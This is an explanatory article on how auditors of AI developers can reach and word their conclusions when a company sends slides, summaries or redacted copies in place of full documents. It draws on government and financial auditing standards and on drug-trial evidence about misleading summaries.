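# Audit conclusions when audited parties withhold full documents

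## What is an external audit, and what counts as withholding?

In an external audit, outsiders examine an organisation's records and conduct so that others can decide how far to rely on its claims about itself. Investors depend on audits of company accounts, and legislatures depend on audits of public spending. Many AI governance researchers want something similar for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Auditors need documents, but organisations do not always provide them in full. An organisation may instead send a summary, a slide presentation or a redacted copy, and the auditor still has to produce a report.

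In a hypothetical case, a reviewer wants to know whether an AI developer keeps its published safety promises. She asks for the company's internal risk assessment of its newest model, which managers relied on when they released it. Nine days later she receives twelve slides instead. The fourth lists the tests the company ran, the ninth rates the remaining risk as "low", and the eleventh has a line about a safety committee's approval.

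### The working vocabulary

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. The organisation being examined is the audited party.

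Withheld documents are mainly a problem for external auditors. An internal audit department works inside the company and reports to its board, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. An external auditor starts without that access. However, Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

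Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), the rulebook of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The current edition covers performance audits (audits of how well a programme works) that begin on or after 15 December 2025. It does not bind private reviewers of AI developers, but it suits the purpose better than most accounting rules because it deals with conduct as well as money.

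A criterion is the law, contract, standard or benchmark against which the auditor compares what she sees. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* also allows auditors to use a programme's own stated purpose and goals as criteria. For an AI developer, the obvious criterion is its safety framework, the document setting out how the company will keep the risks of its models at an acceptable level. The condition is the situation that actually exists. A finding compares the condition with the criterion and, where the purpose of the audit calls for it, adds the cause and effect of any gap. GAO's *Report Content* describes conclusions as logical inferences from the findings, not merely a summary of them.

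Suppose the developer promises in its framework to test every new model before release for its usefulness in making biological weapons. That promise is the criterion. The condition is whether the developer tested this model, and when. If the reviewer learned from a test log that testing ended two days after release, that would be a finding. "The developer does not reliably follow its framework" would be a conclusion, and a single late test would hardly be enough to support it.

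GAO also separates three questions an auditor can ask about a control, which is a procedure an organisation uses to limit a risk: whether its design could achieve the objective, whether the organisation put it into operation, and whether staff applied it consistently at the relevant times. The safety committee on the eleventh slide is a control. A chart of its membership helps an auditor assess its design. Questions about its operation include whether it met before this release and whether anyone present had the authority to stop the release.

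### Audits and their neighbours

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, such as asking a model several hundred chemistry questions. Verification means confirming whether one specific claim is true. An audit can include both evaluation and verification.

"Review" is harder to define. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses it for checks against voluntary standards, often self-imposed, and reserves "compliance audit" for checks against legal duties. It adds that audits tend to be more formal and typically give more assurance. But Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for checks on a developer's own safety claims, which may not be legally required. The two papers share several authors, including Homewood and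 Brundage, so the field has not settled its terms. Readers can learn much more from what the reviewer saw and how much confidence she claims than from whether the report is titled a review or an audit.

A certification is a statement that an organisation meets a published standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security. Homewood and colleagues observe that technology companies advertise their certificates but share the underlying audit reports only under non-disclosure agreements. A certificate is therefore a partial disclosure, because whoever accepts it sees the conclusion of someone else's audit but not the evidence.

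### Evidence and assurance

Auditors must obtain what GAO calls sufficient, appropriate evidence. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence and appropriateness to its quality, which GAO divides into relevance (a logical connection to the question), validity (the evidence represents what it purports to represent) and reliability (the auditor can verify or support it). A large amount of evidence does not make up for poor quality. For example, forty calendar invitations are evidence that someone scheduled safety committee meetings, but not of what the committee decided.

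A written representation is a signed statement in which management confirms that certain facts are true. GAO lets auditors request one on the accuracy and completeness of the information they received. In a typical case, the chief safety officer signs a letter stating that the slides reflect the full risk assessment in all important respects. The letter has some value because it commits the signer, but it comes from the same management whose claims the reviewer is checking.

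Assurance is the degree of confidence an audit gives its readers. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states it positively: "in our opinion, the company completed the required tests before release." Limited assurance is lower, and the auditor usually states it negatively: "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company released the model before it completed the tests." A reviewer who looked at very little could truthfully write the negative statement. If the evidence supports neither level, the auditor has to qualify her opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence for AI audits and place reasonable assurance at the second.

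### What counts as withholding

A full document is the original internal record, complete and unedited, in the form the organisation itself uses. An audited party withholds when a reviewer asks for that record and receives something less, or receives it too late to use. GAO treats both outright denial and excessive delay as constraints that auditors should report.

The words "in the form in which the organisation itself uses it" bear on whether the twelve slides count as the full document. If the company's executives approved the release on the strength of those same slides, and no longer text exists, the reviewer has the full document and the company has withheld nothing. The thinness of the assessment may then be a finding about the company. If an employee drew up the slides last week from a ninety-page file, the reviewer has only a summary. The slides could look identical in both cases,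 so the reviewer needs to find out who made them, when and for whom before she complains of withholding.

The table sets out the usual forms of disclosure, roughly in order of how much they reveal.

| Form | Who chose the content | Can the reviewer go back to the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Oral briefing | The speaker, though questions can steer the talk | No; she keeps only her notes |
| Slide presentation | Company staff, point by point | No, unless the slides are the original |
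| Written summary | Company staff, or a firm that the company hired | No; she can only reread the summary |
| Redacted copy | The original authors; lawyers or security staff chose the cuts | In part: the visible passages are original text |
| Supervised reading, no copies | The original authors | Yes, during the session; afterwards only her notes |
| Full copy | The original authors | Yes, at any time |

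The order is only approximate. GAO classes an oral briefing as testimonial evidence, as opposed to documentary evidence (records that already exist) and physical evidence (what the auditor observes directly). Graduate School USA's *The Different Types of Evidence in Auditing and Legal Contexts*, a training text for auditors, ranks testimony as the least reliable kind, because speakers may be biased or misinformed, or may leave things out. But GAO gives testimony more weight when the witness has direct knowledge, has no bias and can talk freely. Half an hour alone with the engineer who ran the tests might teach the reviewer more than slides could, but probably not if a company lawyer were in the room. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation and worries about breaching confidentiality agreements among the reasons employees censor themselves.

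The important break in the table falls between the written summary and the redacted copy. Up to the summary, somebody composed the material for the reviewer. From the redacted copy onwards she reads what employees wrote for one another. Redaction also leaves a mark: a black bar across half of page thirty tells her where the gap is and how large, while an omission from a summary leaves no trace. (A copy with nothing visible except the headings is of course worth less than an honest summary.)

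Other fields already use supervised reading. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", isolated physical or digital spaces for sensitive files, and "clean teams", people who may read confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose using both for AI audits, and Homewood and colleagues suggest document review rooms with escorts. Under supervision, the reviewer works from notes, and her colleagues cannot easily check her reading. The arrangement also has a small advantage. GAO considers examining originals generally more reliable than examining copies, and a reader who sees the file on the company's own system may also see its date, author and earlier versions.

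US courts make similar distinctions. The U.S. Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2021) include a rule headed "Requirement of the original" and another on summaries. According to a practitioners' digest from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), a witness may not recount a document's disputed contents unless the document does not exist or is unavailable. A copy is normally acceptable unless someone questions its quality or the original's authenticity. Charts and summaries can be used in place of voluminous records. Auditors have much the same reasons to prefer originals, but there is usually no judge who can order the audited party to produce them.

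An audited party can send one complete document and never mention another. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, which is the difficulty of confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and governance process. Even if the developer sent the whole ninety-page file, the reviewer would not know whether a second team had written a more pessimistic one.

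### Why organisations withhold

Some reasons for withholding documents are good. A risk assessment may contain trade secrets valuable to competitors, such as training methods or release schedules. It may also describe weak points in the company's defences. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020, so it is reasonable for a company to worry about what outsiders do with its files. An assessment of biological risk may contain dangerous detail. Privacy law can limit who sees records containing personal data, and export controls can bar foreign nationals from some technical information.

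Companies may also withhold documents for legal reasons. If counsel wrote part of the assessment, legal privilege may protect it from disclosure in court, and the company may fear losing that protection if an outsider reads the text. Homewood and colleagues argue that a review may also help establish negligence in later proceedings if it reveals that the company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately. Sharing documents also takes staff time, because several teams may hold the files and legal staff may have to check them before release.

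And some organisations withhold because the document would embarrass them, or would show that they broke their word.

The reviewer often cannot tell these motives apart, because a careful company and a dishonest one can send the same twelve slides with the same covering note. The evidence that would distinguish them is usually in the part she has not seen. To judge whether page forty contains a security secret, for example, she would have to read it. A company can also have more than one motive. If a page holds both the layout of a monitoring system and a complaint that nobody watches it, a company that removes the page to protect the layout also benefits from hiding the complaint. The employee who sends the slides may be following a policy without knowing what the file contains. Selectivity is not in itself a bad sign, since Homewood and colleagues recommend it as the most obvious way for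 a company to limit the security risks of a review.

The auditor can at least test the company's stated reason. If the company cites cost, she can ask why making a new presentation was cheaper than forwarding an existing file. There may be a decent answer, such as that lawyers had to clear only twelve pages instead of ninety, but she can check it. If the company cites security, she can offer to read the file on its premises without taking a copy.

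### Where access comes from

How hard a reviewer can press depends on why the audited party is talking to her at all.

Sometimes the law requires an organisation to undergo an audit, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for certain online platforms and search engines. If the auditor is legally entitled to the risk assessment itself, a developer that sends slides instead has broken the law, and the auditor can turn to a regulator or a court.

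In AI, the duty to disclose more often comes from a contract. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who open non-public information to outside assessors typically do so under individually negotiated agreements, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Whether a company has withheld something then depends on the contract's wording. A company that sends twelve slides is in breach if the contract promises "all risk assessments, complete and unredacted". If the contract promises "information reasonably necessary for the review", the company can argue that twelve slides are enough, and may win. Brundage and colleagues recommend that such agreements define what auditors may examine and provide for quick independent mediation of disputes. They also warn that an auditor may come to feel that future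 work or continued access depends on favourable findings, even if her fee does not.

The remaining source is goodwill. An academic, a journalist or a civil-society group writes to the developer, which decides whether to reply. In this case the twelve slides are a favour, and an hour in a reading room would be one too. The reviewer can ask again, offer tighter safeguards and publish an account of what she requested and received. If the company still declines, it has broken no rule, and the only consequence it faces is how readers react to her account.

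## How much can a summary or presentation prove?

The reviewer has to decide what she can conclude from the twelve slides, whether she received them as a favour or under a contract. Suppose the fourth slide reads: "We test every release candidate for biological risk. The current model scored below our threshold." A release candidate is a version of a model that the company is considering for release. Both claims look plausible, and she would like to state them as fact in her own report.

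### Four claims

If she does, she accepts four separate claims:

- The company has a written risk assessment.
- The assessment describes this testing procedure and records this score.
- The model really did score below the threshold.
- Staff really do test every release candidate.

A company could show auditors a slide with a model's assessment score when the full ninety-page assessment records a much more worrying one. The slide could match the assessment exactly, but the testers could have used an older version of the model. Even if the assessment is right about this model, staff could have skipped the tests for two smaller releases in the spring.

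The slides are decent evidence that an assessment exists. The company would be taking a strange risk by inventing one, since the reviewer has asked for it and may later read it. The slides are weaker evidence of what the assessment says, because the reviewer cannot see what the drafter left out. She has only the company's word that the score is right and that staff follow the procedure.

Even the full ninety-page document would show the reviewer only that the assessment exists and what is in it. She would need the test results to find out whether the score is right, and records from other releases to find out whether staff follow the procedure. The full document would help mainly by giving her names, dates and file references, so that she knows what to ask for next.

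Slides that an employee drew up after the reviewer made her request are more like testimony than documentary evidence, because they are the employee's account of what the company's evidence shows. The reviewer can safely write "the company stated that it tests every release candidate". Without "the company stated that", she would be making the claim herself, with no independent evidence for it.

### An illustrative calculation

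Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much such a statement should change her confidence. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

Before seeing any slides, the reviewer thinks it 0.7 probable that the company tested every release candidate. If it did, she expects the slides to include that claim with probability 0.95, since a drafter would rarely leave out good news. If it did not, she still expects to see the claim with probability 0.6. The drafter may not know about the missed tests, may round "nearly all" up to "all", or may be lying. Once she has seen the claim, the probability that it is true is:

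(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.665 / 0.845 ≈ 0.79

Of a thousand such companies, 700 would have tested everything, and 665 of those would say so on their slides. The other 300 would not have tested everything, but 180 of them would make the same claim. A reviewer who sees the claim is therefore looking at one of 845 companies with identical slides, 665 of which are telling the truth.

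Now suppose she receives the full test log instead, with a dated entry for every test. She still expects a company that tested everything to show this with probability 0.95, but she thinks a company that missed some tests would produce a misleading log with probability only 0.05. Of the three hundred companies with gaps, 15 would now mislead her, down from 180. The probability that the company tested everything rises to 0.665 / 0.680, or about 0.98.

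A slide and a log convey true claims equally well, so the whole difference between 0.79 and 0.98 comes from how easily a false claim goes undetected in each. Someone can write a false sentence on a slide in a few seconds, but to falsify a log they would have to invent entries that agree with the computing records, the staff rota and each other. Honest mistakes are also harder to spot on a slide, because a skipped test leaves a gap in a log but no trace in the words "every release candidate".

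In this calculation, a conclusion drawn from a summary also depends heavily on what the reviewer believed beforehand. A more suspicious colleague who starts at 0.3 reaches only 0.40 after seeing the slides, so the two still disagree widely. After seeing the log, the colleague reaches 0.89, and they nearly agree. Readers of a report based on slides therefore learn a good deal about its author's prior opinion of the company.

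Repeating a claim adds little evidence for it. If the chief safety officer signs a letter confirming the slides, it would be a mistake for the reviewer to apply the formula again, raising her confidence from 0.79 to 0.85, unless the officer had checked the claim independently. An officer who relied on the same drafter would repeat any error the drafter made.

The figure of 0.6 for a false claim on a slide is an assumption, and it might be far lower at a careful company. Because of this uncertainty, accountants refuse to vouch for a summary until they have audited the material behind it. Medical researchers have measured how much some summaries differ from the fuller record.

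### The accountants' rule

Some companies publish shortened versions of their annual accounts, and readers want an auditor's assurance that the short version is fair. Under *ISA 810 (Revised), Engagements to Report on Summary Financial Statements* (2016), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), an auditor may accept this work only if she is also the auditor of the full accounts. The IAASB explains that an auditor who followed the standard without having audited the full accounts would lack sufficient appropriate evidence for an opinion on the summary.

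The work involved explains why. The auditor compares the summary with the full accounts, or recalculates its figures from them. She checks that the company has labelled it as a summary and, if the full accounts do not accompany it, has told readers where to get them. She also judges whether it contains the necessary information, at a suitable level of detail, to avoid misleading readers. An auditor who had only the summary could check little beyond the labelling.

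An auditor reporting on a summary of audited accounts may conclude only that it is consistent in all material respects with the full accounts, or is a fair summary of them. That opinion concerns what the full accounts contain, while the main audit addresses whether they are right. If the main audit ended in an adverse opinion (the accounts are wrong in a material and pervasive way) or a disclaimer (the auditor could not reach a conclusion), she must state that it would be inappropriate to give any opinion on the summary, because even a faithful summary of unreliable accounts is unreliable. In every case, she must tell readers that the summary is no substitute for the full accounts and the audit report on them.

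ISA 810 does not bind people who review AI developers. But risk assessments, unlike balance sheets, have no settled format, which calls for more caution about summaries rather than a looser rule. The IAASB warns that summaries are more likely to mislead because they aggregate information and disclose less of it, and that the risk grows where no established criteria exist for preparing them. The employee who drew up the twelve slides decided alone what to include.

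Under the rule, a reviewer may describe slides she cannot check, but she may not call them a fair summary of an assessment she has not examined.

The standard requires management to agree to make the full accounts available to the summary's readers without undue difficulty, unless the law provides otherwise. This requirement fits AI developers badly, because a developer often prepares slides to keep the full assessment private. A reviewer who had studied the assessment in a reading room could compare it with the slides, but her readers could not repeat the comparison and would have to trust her.

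Another part applies fairly well to developers. If management plans to announce that an auditor has reported on a summary, but to leave out the report, the auditor must ask management to include it. If management refuses, the auditor must take other action, such as informing the intended readers. A developer that published its twelve slides as "independently reviewed" without including the review would create the same problem.

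### Antidepressants in journals and in regulators' files

Drug trials offer an unusually good test of company summaries because the same trial is often described both in a medical journal and in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell the drug. Companies must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the agency to win approval. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) explain that the FDA also receives the plan of each trial before it starts, so a company cannot hide a failed trial from the agency or change afterwards what the trial was meant to measure.

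For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner's group searched the literature for articles to compare with the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, which involved 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
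| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all of those articles would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94 per cent) apparently successful. The FDA judged that 51 per cent of the trials had succeeded. The drugs also looked stronger in the journals. Their effect size, measured here as the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations, was 32 per cent higher in the published data overall, and between 11 and 69 per cent higher for individual drugs.

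Turner's group could not determine whether companies and authors had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them, so the figures do not show that drug companies deceived anyone. *In the Literature* (2009), a digest in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, points out that all the drugs still outperformed placebo. Readers of the journals were therefore wrong only about how well the drugs worked. Antidepressants may also be an extreme case, since Turner and colleagues note that similar comparisons for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs found less of the same bias.

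In the 2022 paper, a follow-up under the same main title, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. One of their examples shows how a summary can mislead without a false number. Two trials of desvenlafaxine had failed by the measure fixed in advance. The only article about them pooled their results and used a different statistical method to handle patients who had dropped out, and the combined result was then statistically significant. That result appeared in the abstract and at the start of the results section, while the separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of that section. Somebody who read only the abstract would have believed that the trials had succeeded.

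A summary's reliability depends less on its length than on who chose its contents and what they had to choose from. The FDA reviews are also a kind of summary, since agency staff write them from much larger submissions. They are a better guide than the articles because the staff had no drug to sell and started from a complete list of trials.

### The oseltamivir review

The researchers who reviewed the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) eventually stopped relying on published articles. Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the drug. Health agencies expected it to prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most and perhaps all of these expectations to a single 2003 analysis that pooled ten trials run by the manufacturer, Roche.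 The FDA knew of the same trials and had concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications.

Doshi and his co-authors were on a team updating a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. In 2010 they turned from journal articles to clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of trials that manufacturers submit to regulators. *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines* gives a median length of 1,351 pages for the study reports of these vaccines' trials and 11 pages for the journal articles.

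Roche supplied about 3,200 pages on the ten trials, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) released tens of thousands more under freedom-of-information rules. Doshi and colleagues found serious adverse events in trials whose published articles had not reported them, and learned for the first time how many trials of the drug there had been. But they admit they did not immediately notice that Roche's 3,200 pages were incomplete. If specialists can overlook gaps in a record that long, a reviewer with twelve slides should not expect to spot what is missing by reading closely.

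Roche changed its policy in 2013 and agreed to share full reports. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues then had 107 clinical study reports on oseltamivir and a similar drug, zanamivir, for *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014). Their formal analysis included 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, oseltamivir shortened the time to first relief from symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions or serious complications. It caused nausea in about one adult in 28 and vomiting in about one in 22.

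This does not prove the earlier claims about complications false. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials could not settle the matter, because none had defined complications such as pneumonia. In their *BMJ* article, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), they also attribute this to the rarity of such events. The full reports showed that the evidence was too weak to justify governments' confidence in it. A summary of results would hardly have revealed this, since the weakness lay in how the researchers had collected the data.

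Even with far better access than before, experts still disagreed about how to read the trials. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* notes that the Cochrane team analysed only the full group of patients who had entered the trials, including those who turned out not to have influenza. A later analysis, funded by a Roche grant, also looked separately at patients with laboratory-confirmed infection and found that only they benefited. But other people can now examine the trial reports themselves. For *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a later group of researchers took Roche's unpublished reports from an open database.

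In *Risk of bias in industry-funded oseltamivir trials*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) also compared the team's ratings of fourteen trials made from long summaries with those made from the complete files. Each rating expressed the risk that some feature of a trial had skewed its results. The summary was the main text of a Roche study report, called the "core report", which resembles a very long journal article. The full report adds the trial plan and its amendments, the statistical plan, the list that assigned patients to treatments, and other appendices. Of 62 ratings of "low" risk made from the core reports, 34 became "high" once the team had the full reports, and no "high" rating came down.

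Much of that shift follows from a change in the rules. With the full reports, the team abolished the rating "unclear" and counted missing information as "high" risk. Had they kept "unclear", they would have used it 64 times. Different people had made the earlier ratings, and by then Roche had been refusing the team documents for about three years, which may have made them stricter. It is still useful to know that in ten cases the assignment list was missing or unclear, so the team could not confirm that the researchers had allocated patients at random. Readers of the core reports had mostly rated the trials as low-risk without being able to check such details.

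Other comparisons count what each type of document leaves out, which involves less judgement. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, the German health assessment institute IQWiG looked for twelve basic items on methods and outcomes in documents from sixteen of its drug assessments. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90 per cent of the items, entries in trial registries on 51 per cent, and journal articles on 46 per cent. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone* reports a similar pattern for two antipsychotic drugs. All 35 study reports explained how the researchers had kept patients and staff from knowing who received which treatment, compared with 58 per cent of the articles.

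None of these percentages carries over to AI developers, so the calculation about the twelve slides should not use 94 and 51 per cent. But most journal articles are peer reviewed and published, which lets rivals challenge them. Slides sent to one reviewer get neither check, so there is little reason to assume that they will be more reliable than journal articles.

### When a summary is enough

Defenders of summaries can fairly say that many of them are accurate and that most readers need nothing more. The medical evidence partly supports this. For the two newest antidepressants in the follow-up study, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, Turner and colleagues found practically the same effect sizes in the journals and in the FDA's files, so a doctor who had read only the articles would have had an accurate picture of how well those drugs worked. Across all four newer drugs, the overall effect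 size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the files, a smaller gap than for the older drugs (0.41 and 0.31).

Omissions can also make a company look worse than it should. *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea* compared study reports on a painkiller, averaging 181 pages, with published versions averaging 13. The articles left out so much about the trials' methods that reviewers had marked the trials down, but the full reports showed that they were sound. A company that did its testing properly may likewise be judged too harshly if it sends only slides.

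Few people have any use for 1,351 pages. A board member may only want to know whether the tests took place and who looked at the results.

It is hard to tell from a summary alone whether it is accurate. Turner and colleagues knew that the newest articles were accurate because they had compared them with the FDA's files. Without those files, an accurate account of a successful trial and a flattering account of a failed one could look much the same. A party that knows what it has left out is also badly placed to judge whether a reader needs it. In 2011 Roche told the Cochrane team that the team already had all the detail it needed. Doshi and colleagues replied that this was for the team to decide, and that Roche had not supplied, among other things, the trial plans with their full history of amendments.

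A reviewer can reasonably rely on a summary if she can check parts of it against the original, at points she chooses, and if the company would suffer for a false one. Both conditions reduce the chance of a false claim on the slides, which is 0.6 in the illustrative calculation. A drafter who expects someone to open the file will look up whether the company tested "all" candidates or "nearly all", and a dishonest manager has more to lose by lying. If the chance fell to 0.1, the reviewer's confidence after reading the slides would be 0.96, almost as high as with the full log.

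Checking achieves little without a penalty, because a company that is caught can just send a corrected slide, and a penalty deters nobody if no outsider ever sees the original. The antidepressant record offers some encouragement, though not proof. Between the older and newer drugs, journals began to require advance registration of trials, and a 2007 US law required many trials to be registered and their results reported. By the follow-up study's count, the share of unsuccessful trials that were honestly reported rose from 11 to 47 per cent. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway. They also report that the authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law uncollected, so the threatened penalty was weaker than it looked.

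Meeting the two conditions for the twelve slides need not take much work. The company could give the reviewer its complete list of release candidates, let her pick three and read their test logs, and agree in advance that she may publish any mismatch. The list would have to come from a record made before she asked, such as the engineers' system for tracking model versions. Otherwise the company could leave an untested candidate off the list.

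## What do auditing standards require when documents are withheld?

A developer may refuse even a request for three test logs. Financial auditors have long faced similar refusals, and the IAASB sets out a procedure for them in ISA 705, its standard on audit reports that fall short of a clean opinion. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, publishes the text as *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*. An auditor who follows it gives one opinion on the accounts as a whole, while US government auditors who examine programmes report separate findings, each limited to what the evidence supports. A private reviewer of an AI developer can draw on both approaches.

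### When a missing document limits an audit

A scope limitation is a restriction that stops an auditor from obtaining evidence she needs. Management may impose one, for instance by barring her from watching staff count the stock. One can also arise without anyone hiding anything, such as when a fire destroys the records or the company appoints her after the stock count.

Under ISA 705, withholding a document limits the scope of an audit only if the auditor cannot get enough evidence through other procedures. For example, if a developer withholds its test log, the reviewer can still give a clean opinion if she can establish from other records that the tests took place.

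According to IRBA's text, a restriction imposed by management can also affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk and her decision whether to keep the client. But she chooses her opinion based on what evidence is missing, and a suspicious refusal does not by itself make that opinion harsher.

### The procedure

Suppose the auditor has accepted the job, and then management restricts her work so much that she expects to qualify or disclaim her opinion. She takes these steps:

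1. She asks management to lift the restriction.
2. If management refuses, she tells those charged with governance, meaning the people who oversee management, usually the board. She can skip this step if they are all managers themselves.
3. She works out whether alternative procedures could supply the evidence.
4. If they cannot, she judges how serious the errors she might be missing could be.
5. If those errors could be material but not pervasive (both terms are explained below), she qualifies her opinion. If they could be both, she withdraws from the audit or, where she cannot practicably or lawfully withdraw, disclaims an opinion.

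The second step is useful because the board may not know about the refusal. An employee may have withheld a file to protect his own department, and directors who want a clean opinion can overrule him. If a developer's founders run the company and fill the board, the auditor has no one else to appeal to.

Before she reports, the auditor must go back to the board, explain why she expects to modify her opinion, and show the directors the wording. This gives them a chance to supply more information. She probably has the most influence at this point, because a director who dismissed a complaint about missing logs may reconsider after reading the sentence that the company's investors are about to see.

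An auditor cannot always withdraw, because the law may require her to finish the audit, for example when she audits a public body. If she has nearly finished, she may choose to complete what she can, disclaim an opinion, explain the restriction in her report and then withdraw. If she withdraws without reporting, she must first tell the board about any errors she found that would have led her to modify her opinion.

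Withdrawing could be the worst choice for a reviewer of an AI developer. If a confidentiality agreement prevents her from explaining why she left, the public learns nothing, and the developer may prefer that to a published disclaimer. Before she starts, she would do well to secure the right to announce her withdrawal and the reason for it.

Irish rules partly address this problem. The Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority (IAASA) revised its version of the standard in May 2026, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) sets out substantially the same steps as the international standard, but it also covers auditors' duties to outsiders. An auditor who leaves an Irish company generally has to notify IAASA within a month and give the reason, so the company cannot keep the departure entirely private. At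 "public interest entities", which include listed companies, the auditor must also report to the authorities any information that may lead her to refuse an opinion or give a qualified or adverse one. A reviewer who works for a developer under a private contract has no such regulator to notify unless some other law provides one.

### Material and pervasive

Accountants usually call an error material if it could change what a reader decides on the strength of the accounts. ISA 705 uses the word without defining it, but it does define "pervasive". Errors have pervasive effects if, in the auditor's judgement, any of the following holds:

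- The effects reach beyond particular items in the accounts.
- They touch only particular items, but those items make up, or could make up, a substantial proportion of the accounts.
- They concern explanatory notes that readers need in order to understand the accounts at all.

This is hard to apply to a missing document, because the auditor has to assess errors that she has not seen and that may not exist. It is more useful to ask how much of her overall conclusion would have to change if the document were as bad as it plausibly could be, since she cannot assess the errors by guessing what it says.

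Two of the model reports attached to the standard show how the auditor's opinion depends on whether possible errors would be pervasive. In both, a company has invested in another business, and the auditor cannot get access to that business's managers or its auditors. In the first report, the investment is a foreign associate, and the auditor decides that any error would not be pervasive, so she gives a qualified opinion. In the second, the refusal is almost the same, but the investment makes up over 90 per cent of the group's net assets, so she disclaims an opinion.

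The standard sorts the possible opinions as follows.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An adverse opinion appears only in the top row of the table. An auditor needs sufficient evidence that a company's accounts are wrong before she may declare them wrong, however much the company withholds.

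A qualified opinion appears in both rows, so a reader has to tell the two kinds apart by their wording. An auditor who found an error writes that the accounts are fair "except for the effects of" the matter she describes. If she could not get the evidence, she writes "except for the possible effects of" the matter. She may not use "subject to", which the IAASB considers insufficiently clear or forceful. She opens a disclaimer by stating that the company engaged her to audit the accounts, rather than with the usual statement that she audited them. In all these reports she has to describe the problem, and if she lacked evidence, she has to explain why she could not get it.

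### An audit of ten safety commitments

We can try the same reasoning on an AI developer. Suppose it publishes ten safety commitments and hires a reviewer to give an opinion on whether it kept them in the year to June 2026.

| Commitment | Cannot be checked without |
|---|---|
| 1. List every release candidate | – |
| 2. Set a risk threshold for each danger before testing | – |
| 3. Test every release candidate | 1 |
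| 4. Log every test result | 3 |
| 5. Retest after any major change to a model | 1, 3 |
| 6. Log every serious incident after release | – |
| 7. Have the safety committee approve each release on the basis of the test results | 1, 4 |
| 8. Add safeguards when a result crosses a threshold | 2, 4 |
| 9. Tell the board about serious incidents within three days | 6 |
| 10. Send staff a digest of the test results every quarter | 4 |

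In the first version of the case, the company hands over everything except the staff digests, which it says contain comments on unreleased products. The reviewer asks again and management refuses. She writes to the board, which supports management. She then interviews a dozen employees, seven of whom remember seeing a digest at some point, but nobody can say whether there were four in the year.

She now has to decide whether this gap is material. Someone deciding whether to trust the company with dangerous models may not care about a staff newsletter. If she is confident that no reader would care, she does not need to modify her opinion. But the digest may be how ordinary engineers learn of a worrying result in time to object. If she thinks that matters to readers, the gap is material. It is not pervasive, because no other commitment depends on the digest. She can write:

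"In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the following matter, the company kept its ten safety commitments in all material respects. The company declined to show us its quarterly staff digests, and we could not establish by other means whether it sent them."

This is a strong conclusion. The reviewer vouches for nine commitments and tells readers exactly where her assurance stops.

In the second version, the company provides the digests but refuses her the records for commitments 1 to 6. She still has a good deal to read on the other four, but not enough to confirm that the company kept them. For commitment 7, she has minutes in which the safety committee approves seven releases after discussing the test results. Without the list of release candidates, she cannot tell whether the company released an eighth model that the committee never discussed. She also needs the test log to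 check whether the committee saw the real results. The same problem affects the remaining three commitments. For example, the reports to the board may all have arrived within three days, but only the incident log would show whether some incidents never reached the board.

The possible effects are pervasive, so she has to withdraw or disclaim. If she disclaims, she can write:

"We do not express an opinion on whether the company kept its ten safety commitments. The company refused to give us its records on six of them, and we could not properly check the other four without those records."

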